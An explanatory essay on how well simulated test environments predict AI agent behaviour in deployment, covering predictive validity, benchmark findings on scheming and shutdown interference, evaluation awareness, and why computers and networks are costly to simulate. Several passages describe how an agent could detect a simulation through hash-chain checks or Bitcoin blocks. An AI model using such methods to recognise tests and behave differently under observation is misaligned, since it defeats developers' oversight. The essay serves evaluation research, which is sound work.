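# The limits of testing advanced AI in simulated environments

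## What is simulation-based testing, and what is it supposed to show?

Simulation-based testing means running an AI system in a simulated environment, recording what it does, and using the record to infer how it will behave in deployment. A simulated environment is software that stands in for the part of the world the system would act on. It responds to the system's actions, much as a flight simulator moves the horizon when the pilot moves the control stick. Deployment is the use of the system by real users or on real systems, outside testing.

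The systems tested in simulations are mostly AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run programs, send messages, browse the web or change files. Testing a chatbot takes little simulation, because a tester can send it a question and read the answer, but an agent needs an environment to act on because its next action depends on the result of the last one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agent safety, only one of which lets the agent act on live systems.

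### Why developers test in simulation

Developers test in simulation mainly because a trial on the real thing can do the damage they want to forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, explains that it can be infeasible to rebuild everything outside the conversation that an agent's tools depend on, but that an unreleased model with access to live systems could leak sensitive information or make harmful changes during the test. Testers can't always repair the damage afterwards. As Li and colleagues point out, a filter can block a harmful sentence, but it can't reverse an email or a payment that has already been sent.

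Simulation also lets testers stage situations that are rare in ordinary use or have not yet occurred. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage research on AI safety. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) note in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models. If testers waited for such cases to occur naturally, they could not observe the model's behaviour until the risk was already real.

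Simulation also lets a tester run the same situation thousands of times and change one thing between runs. Li and colleagues cite a study that ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models to see whether they would interfere with attempts to shut them down. Souly and colleagues separately varied four features of their scenarios, including the purpose of the research and whether the research would alter the model being tested. Two of their four models often refused to help. The comparison showed that the purpose of the research drove the refusals, while removing the threat to the model made no overall difference. That conclusion would be hard to draw from records of ordinary use, where everything varies at once.

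### Five kinds of test environment

Most such tests take place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which a system can act without affecting anything outside. A sandbox may contain real software, a simulation or both. The host is the set of physical computers that runs both the simulation and the system under test.

Test environments differ in fidelity, which is how closely their responses to the system's actions match those of the real environment. Only the actions the system takes count, so an imitation bank website without a working mortgage page has full fidelity for an agent that only ever checks balances.

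In a hand-written scenario, testers write the situation in advance, including its instructions, documents and temptations, and place the system in it. ODCV-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue, has 40 scenarios from six professional fields, in which an agent has to meet a performance target but a legal or ethical rule stands in the way. In one version of the test, testers order the agent to reach the outcome. In the other, they only pressure it with the target, and some models behaved worse in that version. The agent uses a real command line, but the employer and the target are fictional.

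Other testers let the agent use real software inside the sandbox. OpenAgentSafety, which Li and colleagues consider the most realistic environment in their catalogue, has 356 tasks that use a real command line, web browser and messaging software. These programs respond as they would in deployment, but the testers invent the tasks, the files and the people the agent exchanges messages with. Even harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of the tasks where unsafe behaviour was possible.

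A faster method is to have a second language model play the tools, the users or both. It reads a description of the situation and writes whatever the user would say or the tool would return. Souly and colleagues worked this way, starting from an open-source program called Petri. With little guidance, the simulating model sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools and returned obviously fake output. So the team intercepted the traffic between Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and Anthropic's servers, and rebuilt its tools and its pattern of requests. The simulated tools therefore closely match those of a real product, but the model still improvises the user and the output of every command. According to Li and colleagues, ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, needed about 15 minutes for work that took about eight hours in a real sandbox. However, human reviewers confirmed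 only 68.8% of the failures it found as real-world risks.

A world model is a mechanism, built by hand or learned from data, that generates the outcomes of a system's actions. Developers train a learned world model on records of actions and their consequences so that it can predict the consequences of new actions. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, trained a small language model on 6,230 examples drawn from recorded uses of software tools. Given the stored data, the command and the tool's code, it predicts the tool's reply and the change in the data. It predicted the resulting data exactly in 45.3% of 400 cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of seven leading language models. The model was meant for building training environments, but it could also respond to an agent under test. Every response would then be a prediction based on records of real tool use. Wang, Zhang and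 colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that when a learned model produces images or video, their realism may conceal errors about cause and effect.

Finally, testers can replay records of past use. Williams and colleagues take a real ChatGPT conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. The user's message and everything before it are real. But if the new model calls a tool, testers must simulate the result, because the files and services have changed since the original conversation.

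Most tests mix more than one kind. ODCV-Bench combines scripted scenarios with a real command line, and the OpenAI team used language models to supply missing tool results when it replayed programming work.

### From the test to deployment

Whatever the environment, the reasoning from its results has the same form:

1. In the test, the system did X at rate r.
2. The test resembles deployment in the respects that govern X.
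3. So the system will do X at about rate r in deployment.

A test's predictive validity is how well results in the test environment forecast results in deployment. The term comes from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes how that field had to devise measures for things, such as personality, that nobody can check directly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the same standard to AI agents, judging a test by whether its score predicts performance in real use.

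The first step is to count how often the AI behaves a certain way in the simulation. The second is to compare the simulation with real use. The conclusion depends mainly on this comparison, but the test provides data only about the simulation.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a gap, P_T − P_D, where P_T is the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions and P_D is its rate under conditions continuous with ordinary use. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes (works covertly against its developers' intentions) in 5% of test runs, and the developer wants to claim a rate of at most 10% in deployment. If test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false, even though the test result seemed to support it.

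More runs would estimate the 5% more precisely but would not reveal the gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove a general version of this point with two imaginary models. The first always shows the behaviour under test-like conditions and never in ordinary use, while the second shows it half the time in both. Averaged over an equal mixture of the two conditions, both models score 50%, but the gap is 100 points for the first and zero for the second. Only separate measurements under each condition can distinguish them. Before release, there is no deployment of the new model to measure, so the developer has to argue on other grounds that the tests resemble deployment. An assumed distribution of user behaviour cannot replace that argument because, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) observes, future users need not follow it.

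*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviours that could lead to humans losing control of AI systems. Three raters judged each study's external validity, meaning whether its findings carry over to real deployment, and none of the 19 rated high. The ratings involve judgement and the studies cover only models available up to mid-2025, so the result may not hold for later tests. Developers use simulation out of caution, but the reviewers add that testing the most dangerous behaviours responsibly may rule out high external validity.

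A small example shows where the second step can go wrong. Suppose a company wants an agent to manage its shared files, and first tries it on an imitation file server. The imitation could work like *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a test framework in which each tool updates a record in memory and returns an invented observation, without touching any real service. The testers ask the agent to free up space, and in 4 of 400 runs it deletes a file that somebody still needs. Here X is a bad deletion and r is 1%. The company would like to conclude that about one in a hundred clean-ups on the real server will include a bad deletion.

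To support that conclusion, the simulation must reproduce whatever leads the agent to delete or keep a file, such as folder names, dates, signs of ownership and error messages. It doesn't need to reproduce disks or cables.

A simulation may omit features of the real setting that affect how an agent behaves. For example, every simulated file may have a clear owner, while the real server holds fifteen years of poorly labelled folders, or the simulated tools may never time out. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so they try to reproduce the failures in their records. Li and colleagues cite a study in which removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. Omissions can also hide an agent's abilities. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites work on cybersecurity tests in which agents kept improving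 as they were allowed to read and write more text, up to 50 million tokens (word fragments). A test with a lower limit will tend to understate what an attacker could do with the same agent and a higher limit.

The imitation can also contain the right things but get them wrong. Suppose a language model simulates the file server. The seven leading models that Liu and colleagues tested predicted the stored data correctly in only 10–23% of actions that changed it. That scoring is harsh, since it requires an exact match and some values, such as clock times, are unpredictable without running the tool. But a wrong record often came with a correct reply, which is more troubling for a tester. When an action called for three or more changes and the model got the record wrong, four of the models still gave the right reply in 50–64% of cases. Our agent might move a folder, receive a proper confirmation,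 later find the folder in its old place and delete it as a duplicate, which would not have happened with the real server.

The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and take more care than it would on the real server. Researchers call this ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness.

The company may also have made too few runs to estimate r precisely, even if the simulation closely resembles real use. With four bad deletions in 400 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.4% to 2.5%. At a thousand clean-ups a month, that is between four and 25 bad deletions. Rare disasters are even harder to detect. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of containing it.

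### Three claims about imperfect simulations

The complaint that a simulation is not perfect can mean quite different things, and people who make it often slide from one to another.

It can mean that no host, however large, could reproduce the real environment exactly, even in principle. This is a claim about mathematics or physics, so its truth doesn't depend on the budget.

The claim that a perfect simulation is infeasible can mean that it costs too much. A computer capable of running it could exist, but nobody can or will pay for that computer or for the engineers to build the simulation. Williams and colleagues make this kind of claim when they call the exact reconstruction of an agent's surroundings practically infeasible. Cheaper computers or better tools could make it feasible.

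It can also mean that the simulation's flaws change what the tested system does. An inaccurate simulation may be harmless if the system would have done the same things at the same rates in the real environment. Only evidence about the system's behaviour can show whether the flaws have this effect, and the answer may differ from one behaviour to the next.

In the company's case, either claim could be true without the other. An exact copy of its file server might be possible and cheap, but the testers might still have used a crude imitation that misled them. Or an exact copy might be impossible because the real server exchanges data with so many outside systems, but a crude imitation might still give the right rate of bad deletions because the agent never encounters the difference while tidying folders. Anyone who argues that a test result is worthless because a perfect simulation is impossible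 therefore also needs to show that the imperfections change the behaviour being tested.

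## Why are computers the hardest part of a world to simulate?

A simulator can leave most of a world unbuilt until somebody looks at it. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2001) estimated how much computing power this saves. His question was whether people might already live in a simulation run by a far more advanced civilisation, not how to test AI, but to answer it he had to estimate how much computing power a convincing world would need.

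Nick Bostrom writes that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is obviously infeasible, but that the simulator only has to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. It can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and reduce distant stars to the few properties that people can observe from Earth. It can also leave out the microscopic detail of ordinary objects and fill some in when a person looks through an electron microscope. That detail has to look plausible, but the person usually can't check whether it is consistent with the rest of the microscopic world.

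Bostrom makes an exception for systems that use unobserved microscopic events to produce results people can check independently. His main example is the computer. The simulator may have to represent every computer continuously, down to its individual logic elements, the switches that combine ones and zeros.

This did not trouble him much. He estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and he assumed his simulators had a planet-sized computer capable of 10⁴². The world's computers in 2001 were negligible by comparison, so he expected simulating brains to take most of the computation. But he added that as people built more and faster machines, simulating those machines might come to take more computation than simulating brains. AI testers have no planet-sized computer, and AI agents do nearly all their work through computers.

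### Why a simulator can't make up a computer's answers

Computers are hard to simulate because a calculation has only one right answer, and the simulator may have no way to find it without a lot of computation. By contrast, when someone in a simulated world splits a rock, many patterns of grains would be consistent with everything they have seen so far, so the simulator can pick one that takes little computation to produce.

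A long chain of hashes is a clear example. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any input into a string of fixed length, and the smallest change to the input gives a completely different string. Suppose an AI agent in a simulated world picks a phrase and tells a computer to hash it, then hash the result, and so on for a trillion steps. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help, and nobody knows a way to skip steps. Even specialised hardware could not finish in a few seconds.

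A simulator that invents detail on demand could print 64 plausible characters without checking that they are correct. A language model simulating a command line would probably do this.

The agent can detect skipped steps with little computation. It has the computer save every millionth result, which gives a list of a million entries. Later the agent picks an entry at random, hashes it a million times and compares the result with the next entry. If the simulator skipped half the chain and invented the entries, each check has a one in two chance of exposing it. Twenty checks would miss the fraud less than once in a million times, and they take 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

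Verifying an entire plain chain takes more work, because the verifier has to repeat the computation. Supranational, a company that has proposed chips for such calculations, mentions a puzzle by the cryptographer Ron Rivest that took almost two months of computation to solve and about as long to verify. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2018) solved this problem in *Verifiable Delay Functions* with functions that take a specified number of sequential steps but produce a single valid answer that anyone can check quickly. In the variant that Ephraim, Freitag and colleagues describe in *Continuous Verifiable Delay Functions*, the checking time hardly depends on the number of steps. An agent with little computing power could therefore check a very long calculation.

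The argument assumes that a chain of SHA-256 hashes is sequential. Mahmoody, Smith and Wu call a function sequential if no efficient algorithm can produce the answer in much less than the stated time, even with a great many processors. Nobody has proved that the chain has this property, but cryptographers rely on it because nobody has found a shortcut.

The agent also needs to run the check somewhere the simulator does not produce the output. If it compares the entries on the same simulated computer, the simulator can print that they match. But to do that reliably, the simulator has to recognise a check in whatever program the agent writes, and the agent may work out part of the answer in its own reasoning.

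Most computing is easier to fake than a hash chain. If ten thousand simulated office computers install the same update, the simulator can run the installation once and copy the result. It can skip any machine whose output nobody reads. It can also delay a calculation until the agent requests the result, but this saves no work if the agent does request it, and the simulator may then have to run many delayed calculations at once. The hash chain is therefore a worst case, but a tester can't predict which calculations an advanced system will choose to run.

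Bostrom describes two ways for simulators to repair a mistake. They can edit the brain of anyone who has noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene to avoid the problem. An AI tester can similarly delete the suspicious result from the agent's record or restore a saved state, but neither method provides the result of the missing calculation. A tester who restores a saved state still has to do the calculation or steer the agent away from it, and an agent with an edited memory may behave differently from the one the developer means to release.

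### A budget for a simulated world

A short calculation shows how much computing a simulated world can contain. Suppose the host performs R operations a second. In each second of simulated time, the AI uses A operations and the simulated computers perform C. The slowdown, s, is the number of operations the host needs to reproduce one operation of a simulated computer.

The simulated world doesn't have to keep pace with the real one. If it runs d times slower than real time, the host has d real seconds to produce one simulated second, and so can spend dR operations on it. The AI and the simulated computers have to fit within that total:

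A + sC ≤ dR

Rearranging gives an upper limit on how much the simulated computers can do: C ≤ (dR − A)/s. This leaves out people, weather and everything else in the world, so the real limit would be lower.

Take a host with R = 10¹⁸, an AI that uses a tenth of it, so A = 10¹⁷, and a slowdown of 1,000.

| Times slower than real time (d) | Most the simulated computers can do (C) | Compared with the AI's own use | Real time for one simulated day |
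|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.9% | 1 day |
| 10 | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ | 9.9% | 10 days |
| 100 | about 10¹⁷ | about equal | 100 days |
| 1,000 | about 10¹⁸ | about ten times | 2.7 years |

When the simulation runs in real time, all the computers in the simulated world combined have less than 1% of the computing capacity that the AI itself uses. An agent that starts a single fairly demanding program could use up that capacity. If the simulation runs a hundred times slower, its computers can match the AI, but a test covering a month of simulated time then takes more than eight years.

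A simulation that runs slower than real time looks normal to the AI inside it, as long as the AI and every simulated clock slow down together. The testers have to wait longer for results, and they lose the option of connecting the simulation to real people or live services, which can't slow down to match.

The result depends heavily on the slowdown, and 1,000 is only an illustration. The slowdown may be far larger for a simulator that tracks every logic element. It is close to one for an ordinary virtual machine, which lets the host's processor run the simulated computer's programs directly. With s = 1, the same host could supply 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in real time, which is nine times what the AI uses but still less than the host itself can perform.

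The example also assumes that the AI runs directly on the host. If the simulated world has to contain the machine that the AI runs on, in enough detail for the AI to inspect it, then the slowdown applies to the AI too. Its 10¹⁷ operations then require 10²⁰ on the host, and the world has to run at least a hundred times slower than real time, even if no other computer in it is running.

The inequality assumes that the host can divide its operations freely among its processors, but a hash chain adds a further limit because each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a simulated processor is meant to be as fast as one of the host's own, and each of its operations takes a thousand host operations in sequence. Then the world must run a thousand times slower than real time while the chain is being computed, however many processors the host has.

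Running a simulation more slowly does not raise the limit on memory. A memory of n bits can have 2ⁿ different contents. If the host uses fewer than n bits to represent it, at least two of those contents must share a representation, and the simulator cannot tell them apart however long it runs. Suppose the host has 10 petabytes of storage (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), the AI takes up one, and the simulated servers are supposed to hold 20. The simulation can work while the servers are mostly empty, or while they contain files that a short program can regenerate, and extra time does help with regenerating them. But if the agent fills the servers with data that no short program can reproduce, such as readings from a physical random-number generator, the host will run out of space however slowly the simulation runs.

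### What universality does guarantee

A computer can still be copied exactly. A suitably general machine can run any program that any other digital machine can run, a result known as the universality of computation. To copy a machine, the simulator stores the machine's current state, applies the rule that determines the next state, stores the result and repeats. The states of a digital machine are discrete, so rounding errors don't build up as they do in a weather forecast, and even after a trillion steps the copy holds the same ones and zeros as the original.

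The copy needs the same inputs as the original, including keystrokes, network messages and random numbers. A tester can record these and feed them in at the right steps. Wolpert (2024) handles chance the same way in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, by giving the simulated machine an extra tape of random bits to read.

Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, extends universality from machines to whole worlds. He proves that a world containing a universal computer can simulate a second world if an ordinary computer program could in principle calculate how the second world develops. By his definition, simulating the second world means that, for any starting state and any later moment, the computer will eventually stop with the second world's state at that moment in its memory.

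"Eventually" could mean any length of time. Wolpert's computer resembles a laptop whose owner can add more memory whenever it runs short, and he leaves open how much time and memory the simulation would take. He notes that for standard designs of theoretical computer, the resources one design needs are at most a polynomial function of what another needs. That limit is loose, because squaring is a polynomial. A machine doing a billion steps a second would finish a trillion steps in about 17 minutes, but squaring a trillion gives 10²⁴ steps, which would keep the host in the example busy for nearly 12 days.

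A host computer with enough memory can, in principle, simulate another digital machine perfectly, though doing so may exceed the budget.

### Can a computer simulate itself?

An AI company might want its test world to include its own data centre, because the AI will run there after release. If that data centre also hosts the simulation, then C equals R, and the budget requires d to be at least s + A/R. With the earlier numbers, the minimum d is 1,000.1, so each simulated day takes at least 2.7 years or so. Where the simulated work has no shortcuts, s is at least one, so even the most efficient simulator runs slower than real time. The data centre also doesn't have enough memory, since a complete copy of everything it can store would leave no room for the AI or the simulator.

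Some writers think self-simulation is impossible even with unlimited time. A simulated computer that runs the simulation would have to contain another simulated computer running it, and so on without end. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) concludes from this kind of regress that no computer, not even a quantum one, can simulate its own universe.

Wolpert proves that it can, provided the universe meets his conditions. He starts from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene about programs that operate on their own code. Let Q(x, y) be any computable procedure that takes data x and the code y of a program. Kleene showed that some program e, when given x, produces Q(x, e). The program can use its own complete code without containing an endless series of copies, much as a short program can print its own text.

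Wolpert takes Q to be the rule by which the world develops. The function g(Δt, w, n) gives the state of the whole world after a time Δt, when the computer's surroundings start in state w and the computer starts with program n. Kleene's theorem implies that there is a program n* that reads w and outputs g(Δt, w, n*), which is the state of the world at Δt, including the computer running n*.

The computer can only finish after the moment it describes. If it finished exactly at Δt, its memory would have to hold a description of both the surroundings and that same memory, so the memory would have to be longer than itself.

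Wolpert's own example shows how weak the proof's requirements are. The computer reads the starting state of its surroundings and then only counts until Δt, so its own state at Δt is easy to describe. After Δt, it calculates the state of the surroundings at Δt and writes the result beside the description of itself. Its memory then contains the complete state of the world at Δt, although the world has since changed. Wolpert calls this a mild kind of cheating. He also gives a version in which the computer calculates throughout and describes successive past moments, but the record in its memory grows with each one.

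A real data centre can't keep growing, so its memory is limited to some fixed number of bits, n. It can describe a past moment when most of that memory was empty, but it can't always describe its full current state together with its surroundings, because that takes more than n bits. Wolpert's proof answers the argument from regress, but it doesn't mean a tester can have a live copy of the data centre that runs the test.

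The agent may also build simulations of its own. Bostrom points out that virtual machines can be nested to any depth. If an agent in the example runs a simulator that also has a slowdown of 1,000, each operation at the inner level takes the host a million operations. Bostrom raises the possibility that a civilisation running simulations might shut one down when its inhabitants were about to build their own, because continuing it could require too much computing power. Wolpert rejects the related argument that each deeper level must be computationally weaker than the one above, but he is comparing what machines can compute with unlimited time. In the example, each level performs one-thousandth as many operations per real second as the level above it.

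### What a copy of the logic leaves out

A copy of a computer's logic reproduces its ones and zeros, but a physical computer also takes time to perform each operation, gives off heat and has wires that interfere with one another electrically. Chip designers work hard to stop these effects from changing the results, which is why the same program normally gives the same answer on different machines.

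Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, removed those restrictions. He used a chip made of simple logic cells that software can rewire, and let a genetic algorithm design a circuit in a ten-by-ten-cell corner of it. A genetic algorithm starts with random designs, favours those that work best, and makes new ones by combining them and adding small random changes.

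The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none and allowed no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, whereas the tones repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second. A string of 1,800 bits determined the wiring. In each generation, the equipment loaded 50 such strings into the real chip one after another, played ten half-second tones for each and scored the output. By about generation 4,100, after roughly two weeks, Thompson could no longer see any errors on his oscilloscope.

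He then held cells at constant values, one after another, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of them. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output. In one case, fixing the cell's own signal badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though that signal was not wired to anything. Thompson suggested that the cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

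A simulator working from the wiring diagram would treat these cells as idle and could leave them out. It would follow the diagram correctly but get the circuit's behaviour wrong. Thompson stresses that the cells were acting as groups of transistors with continuously changing voltages, rather than doing logic in the usual sense.

The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked throughout the ten-degree range around 31°C in which it had evolved, but at 23.5°C and 43°C its output flickered for one of the tones. When Thompson loaded the best design into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another design from the same population worked almost perfectly there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson did not try a second chip in this experiment, but he worried that small differences between chips would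 cause trouble and planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at once.

A sufficiently detailed simulation could include such effects, but each extra layer of physical detail would slow it further. Thompson writes that designing the circuit on paper would require linked equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, which he considers impractical.

An AI agent that writes ordinary software has much less contact with the physics of its hardware than Thompson's algorithm did. The algorithm rewired the chip directly and was scored on the chip's physical output, so any useful electrical accident could survive. For a software agent, the most likely point of contact is timing. For example, a program can measure how long the computer takes to fetch a piece of data and infer whether another program has used it recently. A simulation that copies only the computer's logic would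 return the right data but could get the delay wrong, so a tester could not rely on it to show whether an agent would steal secrets this way.

### Putting real computers in the sandbox

Testers can avoid simulating computers by putting real ones in the sandbox, or by running real software on virtual machines that use the host's processors directly. Several of the tests in the previous section already give the agent a real command line. With real computing, the hash chain is correct because a processor has computed it. The software runs at nearly full speed, and an agent with its own physical machine also meets real delays, heat and interference.

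When a test involves only a few machines, using real ones largely solves the problem. For example, to test how an agent manages one company's file server, the tester can install the same server software on similar hardware. Thompson's results suggest that behavior can still vary with the individual machine and its temperature, but ordinary software seldom depends on such differences.

Using real computers ties the test to real time. If the rest of the simulated world runs a hundred times slower than real time, an unrestricted real computer does a hundred seconds of work in every simulated second, which would seem impossibly fast to the agent. The tester has to pause or throttle the machine, and this disturbs the timing that real hardware was supposed to provide. Real computers are also harder to rewind. A virtual machine can save its state and restore it later, but there is no simple way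 to restore a physical machine's temperature or every charge in its circuits.

The rest of the world's machines are harder to simulate, because an agent with internet access can reach banks, shops, cloud providers, mail servers and other people's AI systems. To reproduce all their computing, testers would have to buy about as much hardware as those organisations own. The scale gap is this difference between the computation in a test environment and the computation in the world it represents. Testers could not close it with money alone, because the programs and data on most of these machines are private. Even if they used a real server to represent a bank's, they would still have to invent the bank's accounts.

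An agent could use a public blockchain to tell a simulation from the real world. In Bitcoin, computers around the world compete to find a number that gives the next block of transactions a hash below a set threshold. Finding it takes an enormous number of attempts, but anyone can check it by hashing the block. A tester can copy the existing blocks into the sandbox and set the clocks to an earlier date. When the copied blocks run out, the tester can't produce valid new ones at the usual rate without computing power comparable to the Bitcoin network's. The tester could pass in real blocks as they appear, but these would never include a payment that the agent made inside the test.

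Connecting the agent to live machines would close the gap, but it would also bring back the risk of real damage that developers use simulations to avoid. A tester can instead limit how much computing the agent can get. A simulated cloud provider can refuse to rent out more servers once the customer reaches a quota, as real providers do, or the designers can build a world without computers. A quota keeps the computing within the budget, but the test then can't show what the agent would do with ten thousand servers.

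## How far are test copies of computer networks from the real ones?

Computer scientists were simulating networks long before anyone needed to test AI agents in simulated ones, so they have had time to learn where their simulations go wrong. Floyd and Paxson described the main problems in *Difficulties in Simulating the Internet* (2001), first presented in 1997. They wanted researchers to keep using simulation, but argued that no single set of simulated scenarios could show that a new design would work well on the Internet of the future.

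### Variety, change and size

The parts of the Internet differ enormously. Around 2000, some links were modems that carried a few hundred bytes a second, while the best optical fibres were millions of times faster. Most computers followed the same rules for sending data reliably, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), but many groups had written software for it. Researchers could tell more than 400 implementations and versions apart by small differences in how they behaved. Nobody had a full map of the connections, because competing companies had built them and some would not disclose their layouts.

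The internet also changed quickly. It grew from 16 million computers in January 1997 to about 100 million at the end of 2000. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, web traffic doubled every seven or eight weeks for two years, so forecasts from before 1993 were badly wrong by 1994. Even statistics that ought to be stable changed. The median file-transfer connection at the laboratory carried 4,500 bytes in October 1992 (in a sample of 60,000 connections) but only 2,100 bytes five months later (in a sample of 80,000).

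Size makes both problems worse. In a network of 100 million computers, a quirk found in one in 10,000 machines affects 10,000 of them, and rare events happen somewhere all the time. Floyd and Paxson add that a method that works well for tens of thousands of computers can become impractical for a thousand times as many.

Recording real traffic and playing it back in a simulated network usually fails because TCP senders slow down when they detect congestion. The timing of the recorded traffic therefore depends on how busy the network was that day, which the recording does not show. The same senders would have behaved differently on a faster or emptier simulated network, so the playback gives inaccurate results that look plausible, with no sign of the error. One remedy is to record what people wanted to send and let the simulated network determine the timing. This also fails when people adapt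 to the network, for example by logging off because the connection is slow.

Williams and colleagues avoided the problem for one reply by replaying ChatGPT conversations, since everything before that reply really happened. They could not use the user's next recorded message in the same way, because the user wrote it in answer to the old model.

### Which differences matter?

Floyd and Paxson recommend searching for invariants, which are patterns that hold across very different networks and times. For example, people use networks most during the working day, with a dip at lunchtime. Enormous files are rare, but far more common than a bell curve would predict. A signal from New York to Paris takes at least 20 milliseconds, whatever equipment carries it. Building these patterns into a simulator leaves fewer settings to guess. Floyd and Paxson accept only invariants that somebody has measured,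 because measurements had often overturned theory. Real traffic, for instance, stays bursty over periods from a fraction of a second to tens of minutes, although the standard theory predicted that it would look smooth over longer periods.

They also recommend running the simulation with many different settings, usually changing one at a time over a wide range. A conclusion that holds across these runs is more credible than one from a single run, but still not certain, because a setting that makes no difference on its own may matter in combination with another. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since even ten settings with five values each give almost ten million.

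In *Internet Research Needs Better Models* (2002), Floyd and Kohler admitted that researchers did not know which differences between their models and the real network were harmless. They illustrated this with three simulations of data queuing at a congested link, using the same link and the same method of managing the queue each time. In the first simulation, 80 long transfers all had the same round-trip delay, and the queue grew and shrank in a regular rhythm. When Floyd and Kohler gave the transfers a range of delays, as on the real Internet, the rhythm disappeared. When they replaced most of the long transfers with short web traffic, both the queue and its average length swung more widely. Yet the link was at least 98.6% busy in all three simulations, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would have thought they agreed.

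Floyd and Kohler therefore advise against building one model of the whole Internet for everybody. They say researchers should model the features that matter to a particular question and check that the others can safely be simplified. An AI tester can follow the same advice, but choosing the features is harder. Floyd and Kohler knew they were studying a queue, whereas an agent may use parts of the network that the tester did not expect.

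Several changes that Floyd and Paxson listed as possibilities have since happened. People now routinely go online through wireless links and handheld devices, and many websites deliver pages and videos from copies stored near their users. Companies have also moved much of their computing into the data centres of a few cloud providers, so one provider's failure can affect thousands of other organisations. Testers can now run the actual software on virtual machines, whereas earlier researchers often had only a simplified model of it. This removes many errors of detail, but testers still have to supply enough machines, realistic traffic and everything outside the test network.

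### How long a detailed copy takes

Virtual machines run real software quickly, but a tester who also wants to reproduce the processor's inner workings needs a detailed hardware simulator. One example is gem5, an open-source program that chip designers use to study machines before anyone builds them.

The speed of such simulators depends on how much detail they model. Suppose a simulator reproduces 100,000 processor instructions a second, and a busy server with 32 processor cores performs about 100 billion a second. Simulating one second of the server's work would then take a million seconds, or nearly 12 days. Simulating one second of a thousand such servers would take about 32 years. A thousand copies of the simulator, one for each server, could reduce this to 12 days if they lost no time exchanging messages.

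Engineers can speed this up by loading the simulated design onto reprogrammable chips. If the simulation then runs 1,000 times slower than the real server, as in the earlier budget example, simulating one second of one server's operation takes about 17 minutes. Simulating a thousand servers takes just as long if the tester buys a thousand times as much equipment. A simulation this detailed is practical for studying a new chip over a few seconds of simulated time, but hardly practical for watching an agent run a company's network for a month.

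### Faults that appear only at scale

Testers can save money by copying only a few of the machines, but then some faults never appear. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) collects 38 faults from large storage and data-processing systems. All had affected users, and such faults typically stay hidden in small and medium-sized installations.

One of them occurred in Cassandra, a database that divides its data among many computers, called nodes. The nodes constantly pass one another short messages, known as gossip, about which nodes are working. The fault developed like this:

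1. An operator removed a node, and the node announced that it was leaving.
2. Every other node recalculated which nodes should hold which data.
3. The calculation kept the processors so busy that the nodes fell behind with their gossip.
4. Nodes that had heard nothing recent about a healthy neighbour marked it as dead.
5. The late messages arrived, the nodes marked their neighbour as alive again, and soon the same thing happened to another one.

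When nodes wrongly treat healthy neighbours as dead, users may be unable to reach some of their data. The work in step 2 grew roughly with N³(log N)³, where N is the number of nodes, so going from 128 to 256 nodes multiplied it by about 12. When Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues reproduced the fault, they saw false alarms with 256 nodes but none with 128. A tester extrapolating from smaller clusters would have predicted no false alarms at any size.

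Cassandra's developers found a faster method for the calculation, but the fault returned when they added a feature that divided each machine's share of the data into many parts, 256 for example, because the calculation then had to cover every part. About a year later, a different change brought the fault back. The developers had adopted their method of detecting dead nodes because in theory it worked well at large scale, but the theory did not include the time a node spends on other calculations. A customer with more than 500 nodes reported one of the later versions of the fault, and the developers assigned to fix it had no cluster of that size to reproduce it on.

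A single bad part can also slow down a large system. *Fail-slow at Scale*, a 2018 study of hardware faults, describes a network card that should have sent a billion bits a second but dropped to a thousand. Its machine held up others until a cluster of 100 nodes was making almost no progress. A simulation in which every machine either works or stops would not reproduce this slowdown.

### Failures that outlast their cause

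Some systems stay broken after the original problem is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, calls this a metastable failure. A temporary shock overloads the system, and the system's own response to the overload keeps it overloaded.

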